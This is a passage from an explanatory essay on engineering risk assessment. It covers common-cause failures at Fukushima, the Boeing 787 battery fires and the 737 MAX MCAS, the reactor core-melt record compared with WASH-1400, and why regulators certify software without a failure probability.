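Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which powered the instruments and controls for cooling systems that could work without the generators. Fuel in Unit 1 began to melt that evening. Unit 3 kept its batteries, and its steam-driven pumps cooled the fuel for about a day and a half before it overheated. A steam-driven pump at Unit 2 ran uncontrolled for almost three days, and the fuel there melted after it stopped. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in three reactor buildings. One was Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel, because hydrogen had reached it from Unit 3 through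 shared exhaust pipes.

The surviving generator was air-cooled and stood in a separate building on higher ground beside Unit 6. Workers used it to power Units 5 and 6, and neither suffered core damage.

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the wave that reached the area from Chile in 1960. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2008 its engineers also calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres, based on a government panel's view that a great earthquake could happen further south than the records showed. TEPCO asked for more research, and by 2011 it had built no defences against such a wave. Japanese guidance also let designers ignore a long loss of all alternating-current power, on the assumption that workers would soon repair a power line or a generator.

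If each of the twelve generators had an independent 5 percent chance of being unavailable, the chance of losing at least eleven would be about 6 in 100 trillion. But the risk depended on the yearly chance of a flood above 10 metres, which nobody could estimate from diesel engine service records. A beta factor based on ordinary generator failures would not have accounted for it either. Analysts can treat a tsunami as an initiating event and assume that everything below the waterline fails, but they must then estimate how often very large tsunamis occur, and the historical record contains few of them.

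### Separation and different designs

Separating redundant parts protects them from local damage only if they are farther apart than the damage spreads. The DC-10's pipes were far enough apart to survive a small fire, but not a burst engine. At Fukushima, putting two generators in different basements would have protected them from a fire in one room, but not from the tsunami. Separation also doesn't help when every copy has the same defect, for example because they all came from a faulty batch.

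Different designs can protect against that kind of mistake. Suppose that the standby in the three-channel system works on another principle, so that a cause that disables both active channels leaves it unharmed. A catastrophe then also requires the standby to have failed separately, which has an average probability of 5 percent:

(1 in 1 million) × 0.05 = 5 in 100 million

That is still 50 times the limit. With an automatic test before every flight, the standby's probability of failure falls to 1 in 10,000 and the overall probability to 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. The test is very effective once the standby is different, although it was useless against shared causes when all three channels were identical.

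The benefit depends on how different the designs really are. Two kinds of pump may still need the same electrical supply, and engineers working from the same mistaken requirement can build the same fault into both. Independently written versions of a program can share errors too.

### Looking for shared causes in an aircraft

The FAA warns that the independence assumed in a calculation "may not exist in the practical sense", and its guidance describes three kinds of study to check that assumption.

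In a zonal safety analysis, engineers check each area of the aircraft for hazards created by parts being close together. They might find a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto a connector, or a bundle of wires that an installer could route too close to a hot duct. Each failure might be tolerable alone but dangerous because of the parts nearby. The method is poorly suited to finding a fault shared by two identical computers at opposite ends of the aircraft.

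A particular-risk analysis starts with a threat from outside the system, such as a fire, a bird strike, lightning, a burst tyre or engine fragments, and traces everything it could damage. It covers only the threats that engineers have listed. For the DC-10, engineers would have drawn the paths of fragments from the tail engine and marked every pipe those paths crossed. The result depends on which fragments they assume. The NTSB found that the damage to Flight 232 did not match the predictions in the FAA's 1988 guidance, which did not specifically address large pieces of a fan disk.

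In a common-mode analysis, engineers look for anything that could cause all the failures that the fault tree combines under an AND gate, including mistakes in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance. In 1983 mechanics left the same oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011. All three leaked oil and stopped during the flight, but the crew restarted one and landed in Miami. Reviewers can find a problem like this by asking who services the engines and when, but they will probably miss a misunderstood requirement if they misunderstand it the same way the designers did.

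Safety devices can themselves be a shared cause. The FAA's examples include overheating protection that disconnects several systems at once.

These studies can still miss some failures. In a 2006 safety report, the NTSB was concerned that assessments of critical systems omitted certain structural failures and failures in how people and systems interact. It wanted manufacturers and regulators to keep reassessing those systems after they entered service. NASA (2008) drew a similar lesson from Flight 232 and advised its engineers to periodically re-examine the assumptions behind their safety margins.

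A design violates the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures if one shared cause could disable all three channels, however small β is, so none of the three studies needs to produce a probability.

### Defence in depth in reactors

Reactor regulators rely on defence in depth, in which each layer of protection is meant to work if the earlier ones fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels. Designers first try to prevent faults, then give operators the means to detect and correct them. Safety systems keep a fault from damaging the core. If the core is damaged, other equipment and procedures limit the release of radioactive material, and emergency plans protect the people outside.

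This approach gives some protection against accidents that nobody foresaw. A containment building holds back radioactive material whether the fuel melted because of a broken pipe or because of something missing from every event tree. But the layers have to be independent, like the channels of an aircraft system. At Fukushima the flood disabled the safety systems and much of what operators needed to limit the damage, including instruments and the electricity to open vents. The earthquake and the loss of power also crippled the off-site emergency centre, and its staff later had to leave because of radiation.

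In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power at every reactor on a site at once. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators, protected from floods and earthquakes, and can bring in more from regional stores. Workers can use this equipment even if nobody foresaw what would disable the installed systems, but they have to reach it and connect it in time, possibly in the dark and among debris.

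Regulators keep these layers even where the calculated risk is very low, because the calculation may omit an important cause of failure. A plant owner seeking to weaken one layer might calculate a negligible increase in core damage frequency by assuming that the others would fail independently. The NRC's separate defence-in-depth test for plant changes guards against that mistake.

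## How the calculated probabilities compare with experience

Airliners now have fatal accidents at about one-twentieth of the rate per flight hour that British officials used as their baseline when they wrote Concorde's standard, and system failures cause only a minority of these accidents. Yet the safety assessments of two recent aircraft, the Boeing 787 and the 737 MAX, missed dangers that appeared within two years of the first passenger flights. Reactors have had too few accidents for such a clear comparison, and people who count the same core melts disagree about whether the calculated probabilities are too low.

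### Airliner accidents today

Airlines had 85 accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. That is 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before. The Flight Safety Foundation gives ICAO's rate for fatal accidents as 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counts accidents differently and found 51 in 2025, eight of them fatal (IATA, 2026). Over the five years to 2025, it found one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights.

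A single year's death toll is weak evidence about safety, because one crash can account for most of it. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 in 2025 even though fatal accidents became rarer. Of the 387, 260 died in June when an Air India Boeing 787 lost power after take-off and crashed.

A decade gives a steadier figure. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 31 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets from 2016 to 2025, excluding those caused by sabotage or military action. Its regional counts and rates imply about 285 million flights, or somewhat more than 600 million flight hours. That is about one fatal accident per 20 million hours, compared with the British officials' starting figure of about one severe accident per million hours.

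Most of these accidents had little to do with the failures that the one-in-a-billion target covers. Landing takes up about 1 percent of flight time but accounted for 35 percent of the fatal accidents, and aircraft that ran off runways or landed badly were among the largest groups. Boeing's summary lists five of the 31 accidents under failure of a system, component or engine, but the true number is at least six. Because the summary gives each accident a single main category, it includes the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash of 2019 in that group but leaves out the Lion Air crash of 2018, in which the same system malfunctioned.

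Six accidents in 600 million hours is one per 100 million hours. The British allowance for all catastrophic system failures together was one per 10 million, which would have permitted about 60. Boeing leaves out the Air India crash because its cause was undetermined, and some engine failures fall under other rules, but adding or removing a few accidents would leave the total well below 60.

The accident record is good evidence that certification, maintenance and accident investigation together keep system failures rare, but almost no evidence that any particular failure condition meets its own limit. All the large jets in Boeing's count have flown 1,969 million hours since 1959. If they had all shared a failure condition with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour, we would expect it to have occurred about twice in those 66 years. A single aircraft type has flown far fewer hours,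 so its record can expose only large errors in the calculated probabilities. The record also reflects repairs made after unexpected failures, so the accident rate can be low even if some of the original assessments were wrong.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

The 787 was the first large airliner designed to have permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. Its two large batteries were the same eight-cell model. One was the main battery, and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity.

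Boeing classified a battery venting smoke and fire as a catastrophic failure, with a probability limit of one in a billion per flight hour. It classified a battery venting gas or smoke without fire as a hazardous failure, with a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour. NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) describes how Boeing concluded that the design met both limits.

The battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. From this record, Boeing estimated that one of an aircraft's 16 cells would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. On the statistics alone, that rate was plausible, because supporting it with 95 percent confidence would have taken about 480 million hours of industrial use without a failure, or roughly four years per cell.

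The estimated probability of fire depended on which causes the analysis counted. Boeing believed that a battery could catch fire only if it was overcharged, so it required protection that would make overcharging extremely improbable. It had considered a short circuit inside a cell, but assumed that the damage would stay in that cell and produce only smoke. It based this assumption on a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a preproduction battery. Smoke came out, and the neighbouring cells grew warmer but did not vent.

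On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A short circuit in one cell of the auxiliary battery had made that cell overheat uncontrollably, and the overheating spread to the other seven cells. A mechanic saw two flames at the battery case. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. The FAA grounded the American fleet, and authorities elsewhere grounded theirs.

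The worldwide fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of venting events in that time was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The NTSB considered the statistical method consistent with industry practice, but could not find any documented comparison between the industrial cells' working conditions and those on an aircraft, where load, temperature and air pressure change differently. The nail test was also weak evidence, because GS Yuasa had run it only once, near the usual temperature of the equipment bay instead of the battery's maximum, and with the battery case ungrounded, although the case on the aircraft was grounded. When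 Japanese investigators later ran three such tests, overheating spread in both batteries with grounded cases but not in the ungrounded one.

So the fire calculation omitted the branch of the fault tree in which an internal short circuit starts a fire. Overcharge protection, however reliable, could not make fire extremely improbable while that other cause remained. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed this, partly because the assessment never stated its assumption that overheating would stay in one cell. The FAA had warned in 2006 that aviation had limited experience with these batteries and that they were more prone to internal failure than older kinds.

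Boeing changed the cells' insulation and put each battery in a steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. The enclosure and duct follow the logic of fail-safe design, because they limit the harm from a battery failure even if the estimated probability of failure with the new insulation is wrong. The industry learned of its mistake from two events in which nobody died.

### The 737 MAX

The error in the 737 MAX assessment came earlier in the process, when Boeing put a failure condition in too mild a severity class. As a result, the rules did not require the analysis that might have exposed the danger.

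The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these changed how it handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS acted on the reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow.

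In late 2012 Boeing tested in a simulator what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. MCAS could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and Boeing classed the failure condition as major. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed but kept the classification, because it considered the failure more dangerous at high speed, where the limit had hardly changed. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, is inconsistent about how Boeing checked this. According to one passage, pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but according to another, Boeing simulated only the 0.6 degrees.

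The class depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it at once with the normal controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. According to AirlineRatings, the guidance gave pilots three seconds to respond.

The simulator sessions made Boeing's assumptions look safer than they were. Engineers moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. As NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains, a false reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The test pilots therefore had to handle only the stabiliser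 movement, without these confusing alerts. Boeing also did not consider that MCAS might activate repeatedly.

Because the failure condition was classified as major, Boeing did not have to produce a fault tree or a detailed failure modes and effects analysis for it. A hazardous classification would have required both. A catastrophic classification would also have required that no single failure could cause the condition, which a system relying on one sensor could hardly have met.

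On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Denpasar with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain, with a third pilot in the jump seat, switched off the electric stabiliser controls and flew on to Jakarta. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX led to a similar crash that killed 157.

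One of the three crews recovered. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate a general recovery rate, but the assessment had treated recovery as certain. If MCAS activated falsely once in 100,000 hours, as the major class allows, and 1 crew in 100 failed to recover, there would be one catastrophe per 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit of one per billion. To meet that limit, no more than 1 crew in 10,000 could fail.

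Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, a misaligned replacement sensor, and incomplete reporting of the previous flight's problems. A simple diagram of what MCAS depended on would have shown the reliance on one sensor without any probability estimate.

### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

Reactor analysts had to decide whether to trust their calculated probabilities almost as soon as they had produced any. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team used event trees and fault trees to analyse two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

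The study's summary compared this risk with everyday and natural hazards. It put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at about one in a million per year, similar to the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. Its charts gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

Critics attacked the study's numbers and the way its summary presented them, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Its reasons included sparse data, weak statistical methods and the difficulty of accounting for common-cause failures. The group also found that the study was hard to follow and that its summary described the contents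 poorly.

The reviewers nevertheless endorsed event trees and fault trees, and wanted the NRC to use them more widely. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, the core of Three Mile Island Unit 2 partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but WASH-1400 had found that smaller leaks, equipment upsets and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but one accident could not show whether the estimated total risk was right. Errors that affect every accident sequence alike distort the total more than the ranking.

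### Counting core melts

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, five large commercial reactors have suffered severe core melts: Three Mile Island Unit 2 in 1979, Chernobyl Unit 4 in 1986, and three units at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 and five times the WASH-1400 estimate. Adding the smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 brings the total to eight, or one per 2,500 reactor-years.

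Critics of PRA treat such figures as a direct measurement of accident frequency. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted four meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima in 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 3,625, which they rounded to one per 5,000 to be cautious. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concluded that the record rules out the industry's calculated frequencies with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between regions and improved over time.

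Defenders of PRA reply that the average mixes reactors that have little in common. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment building. Without Chernobyl, and with Fukushima counted as one accident, there have been two accidents in nearly 20,000 reactor-years. That is about 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, which matches the benchmark. Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to tsunamis, and its owner had reason to think its defences were inadequate. The United States has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. It happened in 1979, and the NRC then changed its rules on training, instruments and emergency procedures.

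The defenders also object that Fukushima's three meltdowns shared one cause and so are not independent evidence. To show how much this matters, the table gives the chance that 20,000 reactor-years would produce a record at least as bad as the actual one, first counting Fukushima as a single event and then counting each melted core separately.

| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Expected events | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
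|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC benchmark) | 2 | 32 percent | 5 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 1 | 8 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 (common aim for newer designs) | 0.2 | 0.1 percent | 2 in a million |

Three events are quite compatible with the benchmark. They are more than WASH-1400's estimate would predict, but not enough to refute it. If the count is five, the estimate looks clearly wrong as a world average. Neither count is compatible with an average of 1 in 100,000, although few people claimed that figure for the reactors actually running.

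Counting Fukushima's meltdowns as one event weakens the evidence, but five damaged cores in 20,000 reactor-years is still the best simple estimate of the average core damage frequency. Grouping the meltdowns instead estimates how often an accident happens somewhere. Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, also rejected methods that assume independence. Using a method that gives more weight to recent events, they found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year by a factor of ten. Such a large jump from one accident shows how little data there is.

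The argument about differences between plants is stronger, but the people who make it exclude plants only after an accident. Before 2011, few analysts would have left Japanese plants out of a list of well-regulated reactors. Removing each accident because its special cause no longer applies will always leave a clean record, and the next accident will probably have a special cause too.

The American record alone is too short to show whether the critics' figure or the benchmark is closer to the truth. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years gives a 90 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which includes both. The historical average was probably somewhat worse than early calculations suggested, by a factor of a few rather than hundreds. A calculated frequency for one modern plant may be right, but the world's experience gives little reason to trust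 it unless the calculation accounts well for floods, earthquakes and other causes that can disable several systems at once.

### The chance that the analysis itself is wrong

The 787 fire estimate was low because of a mistaken assumption, and nothing in the calculation revealed the mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) argue more generally that a reader given a very small probability also has to consider the chance that the argument behind it contains a mistake. One of their cases was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, which physicists had argued was extremely unlikely.

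A calculation gives the probability of an accident if the argument behind it is sound. The probability someone should act on has two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an analysis gives a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resting on a flawed argument, and if it does, the true risk is 1 in 100,000. Then

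(1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 100,000 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 in 100 million

The overall risk is about eleven times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second part. Redesigning the aircraft until the analysis gives a probability of one in a trillion would barely change the total. Reducing it much would require better grounds for trusting the argument, or a design that limits the harm if the argument is wrong.

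Ord and his co-authors divided the possible flaws into errors in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. One of their examples is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons but got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute nothing. Ord and his co-authors also used retractions of scientific papers to argue that 1 in 1,000 is not an unreasonably high guess for the chance of a serious flaw.

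Safety analyses contain pessimistic assumptions, but these may not offset the errors that make a calculated probability too low. A calculated probability of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, which happens if the true risk is zero, but it can be too low by thousands of times that amount.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the two numbers in the second part of the formula. If a flaw would raise the risk only to one in 10 million, the total in the example is 1.1 in a billion, and the flaw hardly matters. So the argument can't be used to calculate a corrected failure rate. It does show that anyone who believes a figure of one in a billion must also believe either that a flaw is extraordinarily unlikely or that it would do little harm.

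Experience can change these beliefs quickly. Before the 787 entered service, someone might have given its battery analysis a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and expected one venting event per 26,000 hours if it was. Two or more events in 52,000 hours would then have a probability of 59 percent if the analysis was flawed and 1 in 74,000 if it was sound. After the second event, in January 2013, that person should have raised the chance of a flaw to about 98 percent.

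Adding a second, independent argument for safety helps more than adding decimal places to the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and that possibility adds 1 in 100 billion to the risk in the example. The FAA combines two arguments in this way, requiring a probability calculation and also banning designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. As with redundant pumps, the benefit depends on independence. On the 737 MAX, one mistaken belief about how pilots would respond undermined both arguments.

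### Where the reliability of airliners comes from

If the analyses are so fallible, the low accident rate needs another explanation. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, offers one in his book *Rational Accidents*. He accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but argues that no tests or models could have established this before they flew. Every test differs from real service, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. Some of those judgements will be reasonable but wrong. He calls the resulting disasters rational accidents because they can happen without anyone being careless.

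In Downer's account, airliners are reliable because their designs are stable and have been in service for a long time. Manufacturers change the designs slowly, airlines fly them in huge numbers, and every accident is investigated and the faults found are corrected. After decades of this, engineers know from observation how a design behaves, and they can predict how the next version will behave because it differs so little from the last. The formal assessment then presents this knowledge from experience as if it were the result of a calculation.

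Reactor designers cannot learn in this way. Large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, while the world's roughly 440 reactors can run for a combined total of at most 3.9 million hours a year. Reactors also vary more in design than jets do, and a single accident can be intolerable. Downer concludes that a reactor assessment deserves much less trust than a similar-looking assessment of an airliner.

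The accident record of the 737 fits his thesis well. Boeing's figures for aircraft damaged beyond economic repair, from all causes, are:

| Generation | Losses per million departures |
|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 1.76 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 0.27 |

The rate fell through three generations of the 737 and rose with the fourth, the MAX, and MCAS was involved in both MAX losses. The 787's batteries also departed from long experience. But these figures cover accidents from all causes, and pilot training, cockpit warnings and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Two losses are too few to show that the MAX's long-term rate will be higher than its predecessor's.

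Other aircraft fit Downer's thesis less well. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger airliner, has had no such loss, and neither has the A220. Boeing also lists none for the 787, but only because it leaves out the Air India crash, whose cause is undetermined. Each of these aircraft entered service without decades of flying behind its design. Downer could correctly answer that they inherited most of their engineering from earlier aircraft, but the thesis is hard to test if a new design's success determines whether it counts as a small step or a large one.

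The two Boeing cases also support different conclusions. The 787 case supports Downer, because engineers did the calculation, reviewers accepted it, and the mistake showed up within 52,000 hours of service. On the MAX, Boeing never had to produce the fault tree that could have drawn attention to the single sensor. The remedy there was more analysis, and 346 people died because the problem was left to be found in service.

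Quantified analysis is also useful to people who don't trust its final figure. To do it, engineers have to write down what depends on what, and the analysis shows which failures can stay hidden. WASH-1400 drew attention to small leaks before Three Mile Island, even though the NRC stopped trusting its overall figure. Service experience can't replace this work for failures so rare that they haven't yet happened in any fleet.

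Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have used both methods together for half a century, so nobody can tell from the accident record how much each contributes. Downer argues persuasively that a calculation alone cannot establish a rate of one in a billion, and that confidence in a new airliner should depend on how closely it resembles those that have already flown. He is less persuasive if he means that the assessments add little to safety. When a design has no close predecessor, they may be the only systematic search for fatal combinations of failures before it carries passengers, although the probabilities they produce also deserve less trust in that case.

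## Why software is certified without a failure probability

Engineers do not normally calculate a failure rate for software, because no ordinary test programme could demonstrate a rate as low as one in a billion per hour, and nobody has found another way to measure it. Regulators rely on development assurance instead.

### Why a program seems to fail at random

Software faults are systematic, so the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output, right or wrong. The failures still look as random to pilots as mechanical breakdowns do, because the inputs keep changing. A flight control computer might give a wrong command only for one rare combination of airspeed, flap setting and sensor timing, and nobody knows on which flight that combination will next occur.

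Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that the exponential model used for hardware also fits such failures. If each input has a probability p of triggering a fault, and the program handles K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

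so the failure rate is Kp. A program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 sets of inputs an hour. To fail less than once in a billion hours, it must get fewer than 1 in 36 trillion of them wrong.

A program's failure rate depends on how people use it as well as on its code. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Software also lacks the safety margins of mechanical parts. If a bracket survives twice its normal load, an engineer can trust it at the normal load, but a program that works for inputs 1,000 and 1,002 may still fail at 1,001.

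### The 3/n rule

If a program's failure rate is λ, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After a test with no failures, engineers can ask how high the rate could be and still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If software runs for n hours without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. A 3,000-hour test without failures therefore supports a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. A claim of less than one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single copy running continuously. For 99 percent confidence, the formula uses 4.6 instead of 3.

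Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one in 10 billion per hour. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a program that only just met that target.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
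| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Computers are much cheaper now, and a million simulated copies could together run for 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible, but add that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment is trustworthy. If real flights meet some condition once in a million hours and the simulator never produces it, no number of simulated hours will reveal a fault that only this condition triggers.

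The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* also sets out strict conditions for the rule. The code must stay the same throughout the test, the inputs must occur as often as they will in service, and the testers must notice every failure. If the code is updated, testing has to start again from zero.

Engineers can still measure higher failure rates, and Rushby considers statistical testing feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. For a small enough program, testers can even try every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags has 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core machine could test in under four hours at that speed. Testing every input quickly becomes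 impractical if the program has memory or takes a few more inputs.

### Why removing bugs does not close the gap

Testing usually finds failures, and programmers fix the faults behind them. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If each fix cuts the failure rate by a similar factor, perhaps engineers could extrapolate to a rate of one in a billion without observing it.

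Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. In the fitted trend, each fix cut the rate by a factor of about four. To meet Butler and Finelli's target at ten inputs a second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued that far.

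Testing reveals the most frequent faults first. As programmers remove them, failures become rarer, so the next fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

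A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Most growth models assume that fixes work, or that the effects of bad ones average out. For a safety-critical program, the only way to check this assumption by testing is to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure, so the 3/n rule applies again.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should expect after a clean test. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Someone with almost no prior knowledge might treat every possible rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person's chance that the program will run for another t hours without one is

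t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours of testing without failure give an even chance of another thousand. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. In the invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft that flies 90 million hours in its lifetime, a million failure-free hours of testing would leave only a 1 in 91 chance that the software never fails.

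Someone who knows more before testing can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of their confidence then comes from that prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini found that to expect a million hours without failure after a thousand hours of testing, a person essentially has to believe it before the test.

A good record with earlier products could support such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and an assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that all ten met their targets, which their makers could rarely prove.

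### Why separate versions do not multiply reliability

N-version programming applies the redundancy used in hardware to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million and their failures are independent, at least two will fail on about 3 inputs in a trillion.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, whose ambiguities had been fixed during earlier use, and were told not to discuss the project. Each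 version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed together. One Virginia version and one Irvine version both failed on 325 cases, compared with an expected two.

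The published counts can be used to calculate how much voting would have reduced failures. An average version failed on 702 of the million cases. In an average group of three, at least two versions failed on about 37 cases. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle.

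Versions of a program can fail together even when their programmers make no common mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version gets 1 percent of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right, then each version fails on 1 input in 10,000. Multiplying the two failure rates gives 1 in 100 million for both versions failing together, but the true figure is 1 in a million, because all the failures occur on the hard inputs.

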